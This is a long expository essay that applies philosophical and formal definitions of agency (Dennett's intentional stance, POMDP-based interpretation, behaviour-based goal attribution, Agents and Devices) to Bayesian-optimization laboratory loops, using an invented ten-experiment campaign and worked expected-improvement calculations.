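# Formal Definitions of Agency Applied to Bayesian-Optimization Experiment Loops

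## How a Bayesian-optimization experiment loop works

Bayesian optimization finds the best setting of a process when each trial is slow or costly and the formula linking the setting to the result is unknown. A program fits a statistical model to the trials so far, uses it to pick the next trial, and refits it when the result comes in. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the idea to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s, and says the method is typically used with up to about twenty adjustable quantities and a few hundred trials.

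Laboratories can build Bayesian optimization into an experiment loop, in which software chooses an experiment, equipment runs and measures it, and the software uses the reading (the number the instrument returns) to choose the next one. A campaign is one complete run of the loop, from the first experiment to the final recommended recipe. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists Bayesian optimization, active learning, and evolutionary search among the common ways of choosing experiments in such "self-driving" laboratories.

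The loop can appear to pursue a goal because it tries a few recipes, drops the poor ones and keeps returning to a good one without human intervention. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed formal criteria for telling a goal-directed agent from a mere mechanism. An experiment loop is a convenient case for applying them because its objective is written in code, and anyone with the record and the settings can recompute each choice.

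### What people settle beforehand

People choose the search space, which is the set of recipes the software may propose, and the objective, which is the number used to rank results. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) remark in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that defining the objective sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm, since the software can only optimize the quantity its model receives. People can use a property such as conductivity directly as the objective. If the aim is to hit a target value, they can use minus the distance from the target, so that a perfect match scores zero and any other result scores lower.

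*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, late 2026) describes a small loop in which a robot mixed red, yellow and blue food dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measured how strongly each mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths. Before the optimizer began work, the researchers had chosen the liquids, the total volume, the target absorbances and the objective, which was the negative mean squared error between the measured and target absorbances. They had also set a budget of 48 mixtures, the first 12 of them random.

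People can also put their own knowledge into the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a group growing thin films of lanthanum aluminate who expected the best films near a one-to-one ratio of the two metals, so they multiplied each candidate's score by a weight that favoured that region. The loop reached a good film within 15 growth runs, compared with 43 for the same method without the weight. Some of a loop's performance may therefore come from its designers' knowledge.

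### The surrogate model

The surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the reading of an untried recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. It is usually a Gaussian process, which can be pictured as all the curves that might link recipe to result, each weighted by its plausibility. Each reading shifts weight towards the curves that pass close to it, so the plausible curves lie close together near recipes already tried and spread out farther away. For any recipe $x$, the model gives a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$.

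How far one reading carries depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the results of two recipes go together. A common one for a single variable such as temperature is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets how much the results vary overall and $l$, the length scale, sets how far apart two recipes can lie and still resemble each other. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, and at two it is 0.14. Software normally fits $l$ to the data.

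Far from the measured points, the model's prediction gradually returns to the prior mean, the value the model assumes before it has any data. Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that a high prior mean makes untried regions look promising and leads the loop to explore them, while a low one keeps it close to what has already worked. The loop can therefore appear bold or cautious because of a constant that someone chose.

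Readings carry noise, so the model treats each one as the true property plus a random error. Take a single recipe on its own, with a prior standard deviation of 8 and an instrument whose noise has a standard deviation of 4. After $n$ readings of that recipe,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2} = \frac{1}{8^2} + \frac{n}{4^2},$$

which gives a standard deviation of 3.6 after one reading, 2.7 after two and 1.6 after six. It never reaches zero, and so a recipe that the loop has already tried can still come out on top when the software scores the candidates again.

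### Expected improvement

The acquisition function is the formula that scores each candidate experiment from the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty. The loop next runs the candidate with the highest score, which is all that "choosing" means here. The acquisition function and the routine that finds its maximum together make up the selection rule.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Let $y_{\text{best}}$ be the best reading so far. If the true value at a candidate is $f(x)$, the improvement is $f(x) - y_{\text{best}}$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Nobody knows $f(x)$ yet, so the software averages the improvement over the surrogate's distribution. For a normal distribution the average has a closed form, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives as

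$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$.

Suppose the best reading so far is 70. Candidate A has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 1, so $z = 2$. Candidate B has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 8, so $z = -0.25$. Then

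$$\mathrm{EI}(A) = 2 \times 0.977 + 1 \times 0.054 \approx 2.01,$$

$$\mathrm{EI}(B) = -2 \times 0.401 + 8 \times 0.387 \approx 2.29.$$

The loop runs B, even though B has the lower predicted value. A has about a 98 per cent chance of beating 70, but gains only about 2.1 on average when it does. B has only a 40 per cent chance of beating 70, but then gains about 5.7 on average. Any result below 70 counts as zero improvement, whether B turns out to be worth 50 or 69. The ranking is also rather sensitive to B's standard deviation. If it were 7 instead of 8, B would score 1.91 and the loop would run A.

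*Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) calls the gap between the predicted mean and the best value the exploitation part of the formula, and the standard deviation the exploration part. A has a gap of +2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a gap of −2 and a standard deviation of 8.

A person who passed up a nearly certain gain to test something doubtful would seem curious to most onlookers. The comparison between people and the loop also has some use in research. *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* (2021) models how people search by inferring an acquisition function for each person from their behaviour. *Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) distinguishes instrumental curiosity, the urge to seek information that can soon bring a reward, from non-instrumental curiosity, which has no current reward attached. Expected improvement has no term for the non-instrumental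 kind, and uncertainty raises a score only through the chance of a value above 70.

Even the instrumental interpretation credits the formula with slightly too much. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which exactly one experiment remains and the campaign must then return a recipe it has tested, so there is no later choice of experiment for the information to improve. B scores higher because its long upper tail gives it a chance of a very good result, and what that result would reveal about neighbouring recipes does not affect the score. Other acquisition functions do reward learning. The knowledge gradient, which Frazier also covers, scores a candidate by how much its result is expected to raise the best predicted value anywhere in the search space, so a recipe can be worth testing even if it turns out to be poor.

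For comparison, *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory robot that made oil droplets in water, with built-in curiosity and no objective. For each experiment, the program drew a random target behaviour (a speed and a number of droplets) and ran the recipe most likely to produce it. After 1,000 experiments at 27 °C, it had covered about 73 per cent of the observable range of behaviour, compared with about 22 per cent for random recipes.

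### From recipe to reading, and when to stop

Once the software has a recipe, control software turns it into instrument commands and checks that the laboratory can carry them out. The robot then makes the sample, the instrument measures it, and an analysis program reduces the raw measurement, often a spectrum or an image, to one number. Errors can enter at any of these steps. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that the recorded temperature is often the heater's set point, which may be quite different from the temperature of the sample's surface. In the dye-mixing loop of Qin and colleagues, the physical steps took about four and a half minutes per mixture and the optimizer's calculation took about 16 seconds.

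The new recipe and its reading go into the record, the software refits the surrogate, and the cycle starts over.

Common stopping rules end the loop when the objective no longer improves, when it passes a threshold, or when the budget runs out. The dye loop used a fixed budget, so after the Bayesian optimizer matched the first target's absorbances to within measurement error at mixture 21, the campaign continued for another 27 mixtures. The optimizer matched the second target at mixture 34 and never matched the third.

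At the end, the software recommends a recipe. Frazier gives two options, the tested recipe with the highest reading or the recipe with the highest predicted mean. The first is safe enough without noise, but when readings are noisy, the highest one may be due to luck. The same problem affects the "best so far" value in expected improvement. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) considers three versions of this value in common use: the best reading, the best predicted mean among tested recipes, and the best predicted mean among all possible recipes. The worked example above uses the best reading.

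Measurement noise can be large. Gongora, Xu and colleagues built a loop that 3D-prints small plastic structures and measures their toughness, the energy a part absorbs before it fails (*A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, 2020). They printed and tested one design 240 times, and the toughness readings had a standard deviation of 12.8 per cent of the mean. When their campaigns ended, they tested ten new copies of each recommended design before comparing the designs.

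### A campaign of ten experiments

An invented campaign, small enough to follow by hand, will serve as the running example. A loop heats samples of a material at one of five temperatures, numbered 1 to 5 from coolest to hottest, and measures a property of which more is better. The readings are noisy. Temperature 4 is truly the best, though nothing in the software contains that fact. The budget is ten experiments, and the loop runs them in this order:

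1, 5, 3, 4, 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4.

It then recommends temperature 4, where the surrogate's mean is highest.

By stipulation, each of the ten choices was the unique maximum of the acquisition function at that moment. There were no ties to break and no random picks, so the same record of results would have led to the same next temperature every time, and chance entered only through the readings. Real campaigns usually open with some random or evenly spread experiments, as the dye loop did. The example leaves them out so that one rule accounts for the whole sequence. (For the very first choice, this takes a prior and a starting value for "best so far" that together put temperature 1 ahead.)

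The formula explains this order. The first three experiments spread across the range, where uncertainty is greatest. The fourth gives a good reading at temperature 4, and the fifth repeats that temperature. Only temperature 2 then lacks a reading, and its wide uncertainty gives it the top score once. After that the loop stays at 4. If the readings had no noise, the loop could not have stayed there under expected improvement, because expected improvement would be exactly zero at every recipe already tested. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that Bayesian optimization sometimes proposes a repeat, which helps to estimate the noise and confirm an apparent optimum.

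Two simpler methods, each also using ten experiments, serve as baselines for the loop. Random search draws each temperature at random with equal probability, then recommends the one that gave the highest reading. The fixed grid tests each of the five temperatures twice, in an order people set in advance, and someone then picks the best reading. In both methods, the readings affect the final choice but not which experiment comes next.

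Random search tests temperature 4 twice on average, and the probability that it never tests it is $0.8^{10}$, about 11 per cent. The grid tests it exactly twice, and the loop in the example tested it six times. All three methods may well recommend temperature 4, so we can't tell from the final recipe alone which method produced it.

Laboratories use the same two benchmarks to judge whether a loop is worth using. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 111 studies and found that random sampling was the most common reference method. At the median, the reference method needed six times as many experiments as the loop to reach the same performance. That figure covers only the studies that made a comparison, about 40 per cent of the total.

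Gongora and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with a grid in physical experiments on toughness. For the grid, they tested three copies of each of 600 designs, 1,800 experiments in all, and fitted a Gaussian process to the results to find the best design. They also ran six campaigns of 100 experiments each. Three used expected improvement, and all three recommended a tougher design than the grid's. The other three always tested the design with the most uncertain prediction, regardless of its likely toughness, and two of those also beat the grid. So a method can beat a grid with far fewer experiments even if it ignores the objective until the final recommendation. The advantage of expected improvement was clearer in simulations with heavy noise, where it was the only method compared, random choice included, to reach a median of 90 per cent of the best possible toughness within 100 experiments.

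### Five places to draw the line

So far, "the loop" has referred to different things in different sentences. Applying a criterion of agency requires a fixed boundary between the system being judged and its environment, because the boundary determines which events count as the system's own actions and which merely happen to it. Five boundaries suit the running example, each wider than the one before.

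1. **The selection rule alone.** It takes in five predicted means, five standard deviations and the best value so far, and returns one temperature. It has no memory: the same eleven numbers always produce the same answer.
2. **The optimizer**, meaning the selection rule, the surrogate model and the record of results. Readings go in and temperatures come out, and the response to a new reading depends on all the earlier ones.
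3. **The optimizer with the robot and the instrument.** This system heats things. The sample is still outside it, but the set point, the measurement and the noise that the instrument adds are now inside.
4. **All of that with the people who set it up.** They chose the five temperatures, the property to measure and the budget of ten, and they can change any of these for the next campaign.
5. **The closed system that also contains the sample.** The material's response to heat, including the fact that temperature 4 is best, is now part of the system, and nothing that affects the readings remains outside.

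Engineers divide the same equipment differently. Wakabayashi and Otsuka distinguish four roles: choosing the next experiment, carrying it out, analysing the measurement and managing the data. Their data-management role covers the stored results that the second boundary counts as part of the optimizer. A real laboratory may also have parts that the example lacks. In *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model runs the campaign while a Bayesian optimizer suggests the experiments. In the running example, only the people at the fourth boundary can replace the objective that the selection rule, the surrogate and the robot use.

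## The intentional stance: does it help to say the loop has beliefs and wants

Someone watching an experiment loop may say that it thinks temperature 4 is promising, or that it wants a better reading. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that such remarks are justified if treating the loop as a rational agent helps someone predict what it will do, even if nobody finds anything mental inside it.

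### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, an opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works. From the intentional stance, the opponent supposes that the machine has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett thought the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, so the intentional stance was the opponent's best hope of predicting their moves.

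The design stance already refers to purposes, since it describes each part by what the part is for. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so its predictions fail when the machine breaks down or when it works as designed but the design is poor.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that any system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He then had to exclude cases where attributing beliefs and desires adds nothing to what everyone could already predict. For example, one could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but everyone already expects it to stay put.

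The thermostat is the borderline case. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he thinks they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its internal state is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler. Dennett sees no sharp line between this device and a person. As a system gains more senses and ways of acting, its internal states fit fewer other environments, and it becomes more natural to say what its beliefs are about.

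By this standard, the optimizer (the second of the five boundaries) is more like the thermostat than one might expect from its mathematics. It takes in a reading and outputs a number from 1 to 5. It would make the same choices if those numbers stood for five dye mixtures, provided the readings were the same. The third boundary includes the heater and the instrument, which connect the system to temperature, but only through one control and one sensor.

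### Predicting the campaign with and without the code

A comparison of the stances needs some readings. Suppose the surrogate starts with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8 at every temperature, and the instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 4. To keep the arithmetic short, the surrogate treats the five temperatures as unrelated, and differences of less than 0.01 between the prior means settle what would otherwise be ties. With these invented readings, expected improvement over the best reading so far produces exactly the order of the running example:

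| Experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading | 57 | 63 | 57 | 70 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 66 | 67 | 68 |

A materials scientist who has never seen the code, but knows the objective and knows that this material does best at temperature 4, correctly predicts that the loop will come to concentrate on temperature 4 and recommend it. She can't predict that it will start at temperature 1. Dennett's rule is to attribute only the beliefs that a system's experience has made available, and before the first reading the loop has no experience of the material, so a rational experimenter could start anywhere. After the fifth experiment, she can narrow the next choice to repeating temperature 4 or trying temperature 2, the only one without a reading, but she can't tell which the loop will choose.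 Dennett acknowledges the same limit in chess, where the intentional stance often reduces a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen but doesn't determine which one will be played.

Her prediction that the experiments will cluster at temperature 4 is informative because it would usually fail for random search and the fixed grid. Her prediction of the final recommendation is much less informative, since those two methods may well recommend the same temperature.

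A second observer has the code and the record. After the fifth reading, he calculates that the surrogate predicts 67.1 for temperature 4, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and 60 for temperature 2, with a standard deviation of 8. Their expected improvements over the best reading of 70 are 0.19 and 0.40, so the loop will run temperature 2. He can predict every experiment this way as soon as the previous reading arrives. To predict how the campaign will end before it starts, he too has to know how the material responds. He can then simulate the campaign thousands of times and estimate how often unlucky readings leave the loop at the wrong temperature. The scientist can't get that estimate from the objective, because she has assumed that the design is good.

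The scientist therefore relies entirely on the intentional description to predict the loop, while the observer with the code can predict every experiment just as well without it. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for systems that we have reason to think are well designed and reason to doubt we can practically predict from their design or physics. The loop meets the first condition but clearly fails the second, because a computer can repeat each choice in seconds.

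The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which is that attributing wants should unite behaviour that no single mechanism unites. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical mechanism covers them all, but saying that it wants food does. In the loop, one formula, expected improvement, already unites all ten choices. The condition is easier to meet at the fourth boundary, which includes the people who set the loop up, because the formula explains none of their decisions.

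Dennett answers the observer with the code by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He argues that they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, many programs with other acquisition functions or priors would run the ten experiments in a different order and still settle on temperature 4. The scientist's description covers all of these programs, not just the one whose behavior was calculated. This gain is fairly modest for a loop with five temperatures, but more computing power would not remove it.

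### Biehl and Virgo's stricter test

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use consistency as the criterion instead of predictive usefulness. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world. It receives observations that depend on that state, and rewards that depend on the state and its own actions. Biehl and Virgo assume that the investigator already knows how the machine works inside. The machine meets their criterion if someone can assign it beliefs and a goal that fit those workings at every step.

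Biehl and Virgo's machine has an internal state, a rule by which each input changes the state, and an output that the state determines. For the optimizer, the state is the record of results, the input is a reading and the output is the next temperature. Their example is smaller. Its state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in the first of two conditions. The machine gives one output when this number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, which matches the known solution of a textbook problem. The checks below extend their definition to the running example.

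The interpretation begins with a map $\psi$ from the machine's internal states to beliefs, meaning probability distributions over hidden states of the world. Here the natural choice is to let the hidden state be the list $f$ of five true property values and to map each record to the surrogate's distribution over that list. Biehl and Virgo's definition covers only distributions with finitely many outcomes, so a Gaussian process strictly needs a more general version. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so the machine can still pass if the surrogate assumes the wrong noise level.

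After each input, the new internal state must map to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the old belief. Since the material's properties stay the same throughout the campaign, the condition for a reading $y$ at temperature $x$ is

$$\psi(f \mid \text{new record}) = \frac{p(y \mid f_x)\,\psi(f \mid \text{old record})}{\int p(y \mid f'_x)\,\psi(f' \mid \text{old record})\,df'}.$$

A Gaussian process with fixed settings satisfies this exactly. The reading of 70 at temperature 4 moves the surrogate's mean from 60 to 68.0, and the reading of 66 then moves it to 67.1. Updating from 60 on both readings at once also gives 67.1.

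Most software, however, refits the settings as it goes. Frazier describes the usual method, maximum likelihood, which picks the settings that make the existing readings most probable. Suppose the software first refits after the fifth reading and changes only the prior standard deviation. The readings at temperatures 1, 5 and 3 all lie within 3 of the prior mean, so the estimate drops from 8 to about 4. With this new value, the recalculated mean for temperature 4 is 65.3. Bayes' rule cannot move a belief centred on 68.0 to 65.3 after a reading of 66, because 65.3 is lower than both. After the refit, temperature 4 scores 0.019 and temperature 2 scores 0.008, so the sixth experiment would repeat temperature 4 instead of trying temperature 2.

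Treating the settings as unknown too and averaging over all their possible values keeps the updates exact. The settings then become part of the hidden state. Frazier notes that the necessary integral is typically intractable and that practitioners approximate it by sampling. Biehl and Virgo's definition does not cover approximate inference, so a loop that samples also fails to meet it.

The result also depends on the boundary. At the third boundary, the input is the sample's true response, and the instrument's noise arises inside the system. Two runs with identical inputs can therefore produce different records and different surrogate distributions. Biehl and Virgo require every state that could follow a given input to carry the same updated belief, so the surrogate's distribution no longer qualifies as a belief, even though the software hasn't changed.

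### Optimal for which problem?

Consistent beliefs are only part of the test. The machine's output must also be the optimal action for its current belief $b$ in the stated decision problem. Biehl and Virgo define optimality with the Bellman equation, which in shortened notation is

$$V(b) = \max_a \left[\, r(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(b') \,\right].$$

The first term is the expected immediate reward of action $a$. The second is the expected value of the position the action leads to. Here $b'$ is the updated belief, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

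If one experiment remains, the second term disappears. Let the reward be the improvement on the best reading so far. Expected improvement is by definition the expected value of that reward, so a loop with fixed settings passes. (The best reading has to count as part of the hidden state, because the surrogate's distribution alone doesn't determine it.)

With noise, that reward is no longer quite what the people running the campaign care about. Before the tenth and last experiment, the surrogate's mean is 67.0 for temperature 4 and 62.4 for its nearest rival, temperature 5. At the end, the software will recommend the temperature with the highest mean. Another reading at temperature 4 has practically no chance of changing the recommendation. A reading at temperature 5 has about a 2.6 per cent chance, for an average gain of roughly 0.02, so it is the best use of the last experiment. Expected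 improvement still selects temperature 4, because it compares both temperatures with the reading of 70, which was partly luck.

For two remaining experiments without noise, *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) gives the optimal score of a candidate as

$$\mathrm{EI}_2(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) + \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{EI}(x' \mid x, y)\right],$$

where the added term is the improvement that the second experiment can expect once the first has given its reading $y$. Ordinary expected improvement leaves that term out. The loss can be large in an artificial, noise-free case. Suppose the best value so far is 70 and recipe A is certain to give 75. One of recipes C, D and E will give 82, with equal chances, and the other two will give 60. Recipe B always gives less than 70, but its exact value reveals which of C, D and E is the good one. Expected improvement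 scores A at 5, each of C, D and E at 4, and B at 0. It runs A and then guesses among the other three, for an average total gain of 7.3. Running B and then the recipe it identifies gains 12 every time.

So the loop generally fails the test if the stated problem is the whole campaign. It is less clear how much performance the loop loses in practice. Cashore (2016), in *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination*, studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly as a POMDP, and the one-step method reached 98 per cent of the optimum. Usually that comparison is impossible because computing the optimum is intractable for budgets of more than a few experiments, according to *A Bayesian approach to constrained single- and multi-objective optimization* (2015). Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step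 Trees*, developed an approximate method that looks several steps ahead, and it beat existing methods on a wide range of benchmarks. Biehl and Virgo's test requires exact optimality, so on the whole-campaign problem a loop at 98 per cent of the optimum would fail just as random search would.

The loop can still be described as an agent if we attribute an odder belief or preference to it. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) describes expected improvement as the strategy that is optimal if we always assume we will stop after the next observation. This would be an awkward belief to attribute to the loop, since it would be false nine times in a row before the campaign ended. It works better to treat the loop as extremely impatient, caring about almost nothing beyond the next experiment. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to zero, the loop's choices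 are then optimal for all ten experiments, provided that no two temperatures ever tie.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Impatience is one of a great many possible attributions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study how many there are. They ignore a system's internal state and describe only its behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs. They then pair the system with an imagined environment that returns observations and contains an event called success. The system never learns whether success has occurred. If its behaviour maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once, the environment and its success event count as a permissible attribution of beliefs and a goal.

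Under this definition, the attributed belief updates in an unusual way, because after each step it takes in the new observation and also assumes that success has not happened yet. McGregor and colleagues explain this with an example. A system may have a 90 per cent chance of having already succeeded and a 10 per cent chance of not having succeeded. Its choice matters only in the unlikely case, so it should act as if that case were true.

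In the running example, this excludes some natural descriptions. If success means running a temperature whose true value is above 66, a second run at temperature 4 cannot help, because the first either succeeded or didn't. Yet the loop runs temperature 4 six times. Defining success as "at least one reading above 72" fits the repeats better, because noise gives each run a new chance, although expected improvement is not guaranteed to maximize the probability of such a reading.

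Another description always fits. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a system is the unique optimum for some attribution exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. Their proof builds an environment in which the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it keeps to its actual behaviour, and no chance after any deviation. The construction applies to the loop because its choices follow deterministically from its readings. The loop would succeed with probability 1 if it continued indefinitely, whereas a rival that matched it for five experiments and deviated at the sixth would have only six chances of success and would miss them all with probability 1/4,096.

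The fixed grid also passes, although its readings never influence which experiment comes next. Random search is not the unique optimum for anything, but it has trivial attributions under which every behaviour is equally good. Similarly, if the hidden state is the record itself, known with certainty, and the reward is 1 for whatever temperature the code selects, any deterministic optimizer passes Biehl and Virgo's test, including one that refits its settings. A pass therefore means little until someone states the decision problem.

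The theorem guarantees a goal that singles out the behaviour, but other goals always fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues note that in classical decision theory the attributions that fit a set of preferences differ only by fairly simple transformations, whereas here they can be very different in character. They accept that their framework cannot rank attributions, and they doubt that anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by behaviour. That doubt challenges methods that calculate the probability that a system is an agent. Dennett's treatment of the lectern suggests judging attributions by what they help us predict. Attributing a desire to do whatever the code does predicts nothing new, because one must first know what the code does. But if the materials scientist says the loop wants a high reading, she can predict where the experiments will cluster before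 the first one has run.

### Whether the mechanism matters

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this whole approach. If investigators infer agency only from outward behaviour, they argue, then behaviour becomes the definition of agency, and a good imitation counts as the real thing. Outcomes can also hide a capacity, as when the best poker player at the table loses to bad cards. Kagan and colleagues therefore examine how a system transforms its inputs, and they distinguish three classes. A Class I system reacts to the present input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but a fixed rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes with the system's own activity:

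$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t),$$

where $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response, $\varepsilon_t$ random error, $\mathcal{T}_t$ the current rule and $\mathcal{G}$ the way the rule changes. They regard Class III as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

An optimizer with fixed settings belongs in Class II, because its record grows but the way it turns records into temperatures stays the same. One that refits its settings seems to belong in Class III, because those settings control how strongly each reading affects the predictions, and they change with the temperatures the loop has chosen and the resulting readings. A loop that refits therefore loses its natural interpretation under Biehl and Virgo's test but moves closer to agency under Kagan and colleagues' test.

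The classes are less objective than they look. The program that refits the settings is itself fixed, so one could equally count the settings as part of the memory and put the optimizer back in Class II. The same is true of Kagan and colleagues' Class III example, an electrical component whose sensitivity adjusts to its past activity, because fixed equations govern the adjustment. They object to making agency depend on an observer's frame of reference, but their classification depends on which quantities an observer counts as memory and which as part of the rule. They also classify thermostats inconsistently, listing on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for on/off control, in Class II. The thermostat in their simulation follows a timer regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to temperature.

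An instrumentalist, who judges talk of beliefs and desires by how well it predicts, can also reply that the poker example shows only the weakness of judging from a single game. Dennett's test covers behaviour across many situations. A robot following the prewritten list 1, 5, 3, 4, 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 would produce the same record as the loop. But if both received low readings at temperature 4, their choices would differ, and an observer could tell them apart without reading the code. Dennett adds that adopting the stance is optional, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

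The disagreement is sharpest over two systems that respond identically to every possible sequence of readings. One could be the optimizer, and the other a table that lists the optimizer's next temperature for every possible record. If each reading can take 50 values, the table needs about 2 quadrillion entries for the tenth choice alone. Kagan and colleagues would put the table in Class II even if it copied an optimizer that refits its settings. An instrumentalist would describe both systems the same way as long as no prediction about them differs.

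The predictions start to differ when someone changes the system. *Grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model should mirror the causes of behaviour as closely as possible if it has to predict that behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If the laboratory adds a sixth temperature, the optimizer only has one more candidate to score, but the table has no entry for any record that includes the new temperature. An instrumentalist can accept this as a reason to look inside the machine, because its internal workings now affect the prediction.

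## Agent or device: comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Dennett left observers to judge whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system improves their predictions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns that judgement into a calculation. An observer describes the system once as an agent and once as a device, works out how probable each description made the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent. The agent description has to predict better than the device description, whereas Biehl and Virgo's test requires only that it be consistent with the machine's workings.

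### The formulas

A device, in this sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the earlier inputs and outputs, with no mention of a goal. An agent picks the action that best serves some utility function, but makes errors at some rate. It may already know its environment or have to learn about it.

The observer usually doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, and so takes a weighted average over a set of each:

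$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is the sequence of outputs and $x$ the sequence of inputs. The first sum runs over devices $d$ with prior weights $w_d$, and the second over utility functions $u$ with prior weights $w_u$, where $\pi_u$ is the behaviour of an agent that pursues $u$. The results are likelihoods, meaning the probability that each description gave to the outputs that occurred. Neither description has to predict the inputs. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

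$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

To allow for errors, Orseau and colleagues suppose that the agent takes the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. With $A$ possible actions, exactly one of them best at each step, and $c$ correct choices out of $T$, the average is

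$$\pi_u = \int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^c \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A-1}\right)^{T-c} d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(A-1)^{T-c}} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{c}}.$$

The factor $T+1$ appears because the average makes every number of correct choices, from none to all, equally probable in advance. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of placing the mistakes in the sequence, and each mistake contributes a further factor of $A-1$, the number of wrong actions that could have been chosen.

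The simplest device has a fixed but unknown probability for each action and ignores its inputs. Averaging evenly over all possible sets of probabilities gives

$$M_d = \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_i!}{(T+A-1)!},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of times the system took action $i$.

### Circles, straight lines and random moves

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Their agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Their device chose its next move according to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. These two inputs give 24 situations, each with its own unknown frequencies. The device's likelihood is the product of the formula above over all 24 situations.

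They reported negative log likelihoods, where a lower number means a better prediction and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

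The odds favour describing the circling triangle as a device by almost 300 million to one. They favour describing the triangle that goes straight to a balloon as an agent by about 940 to one, and the one that takes a long detour still counts as pursuing a goal. The random triangle comes out as a device with probability 0.92, which overstates how well that description fits, because the method can only divide the probability between the descriptions the observer has supplied. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63, better than either description.

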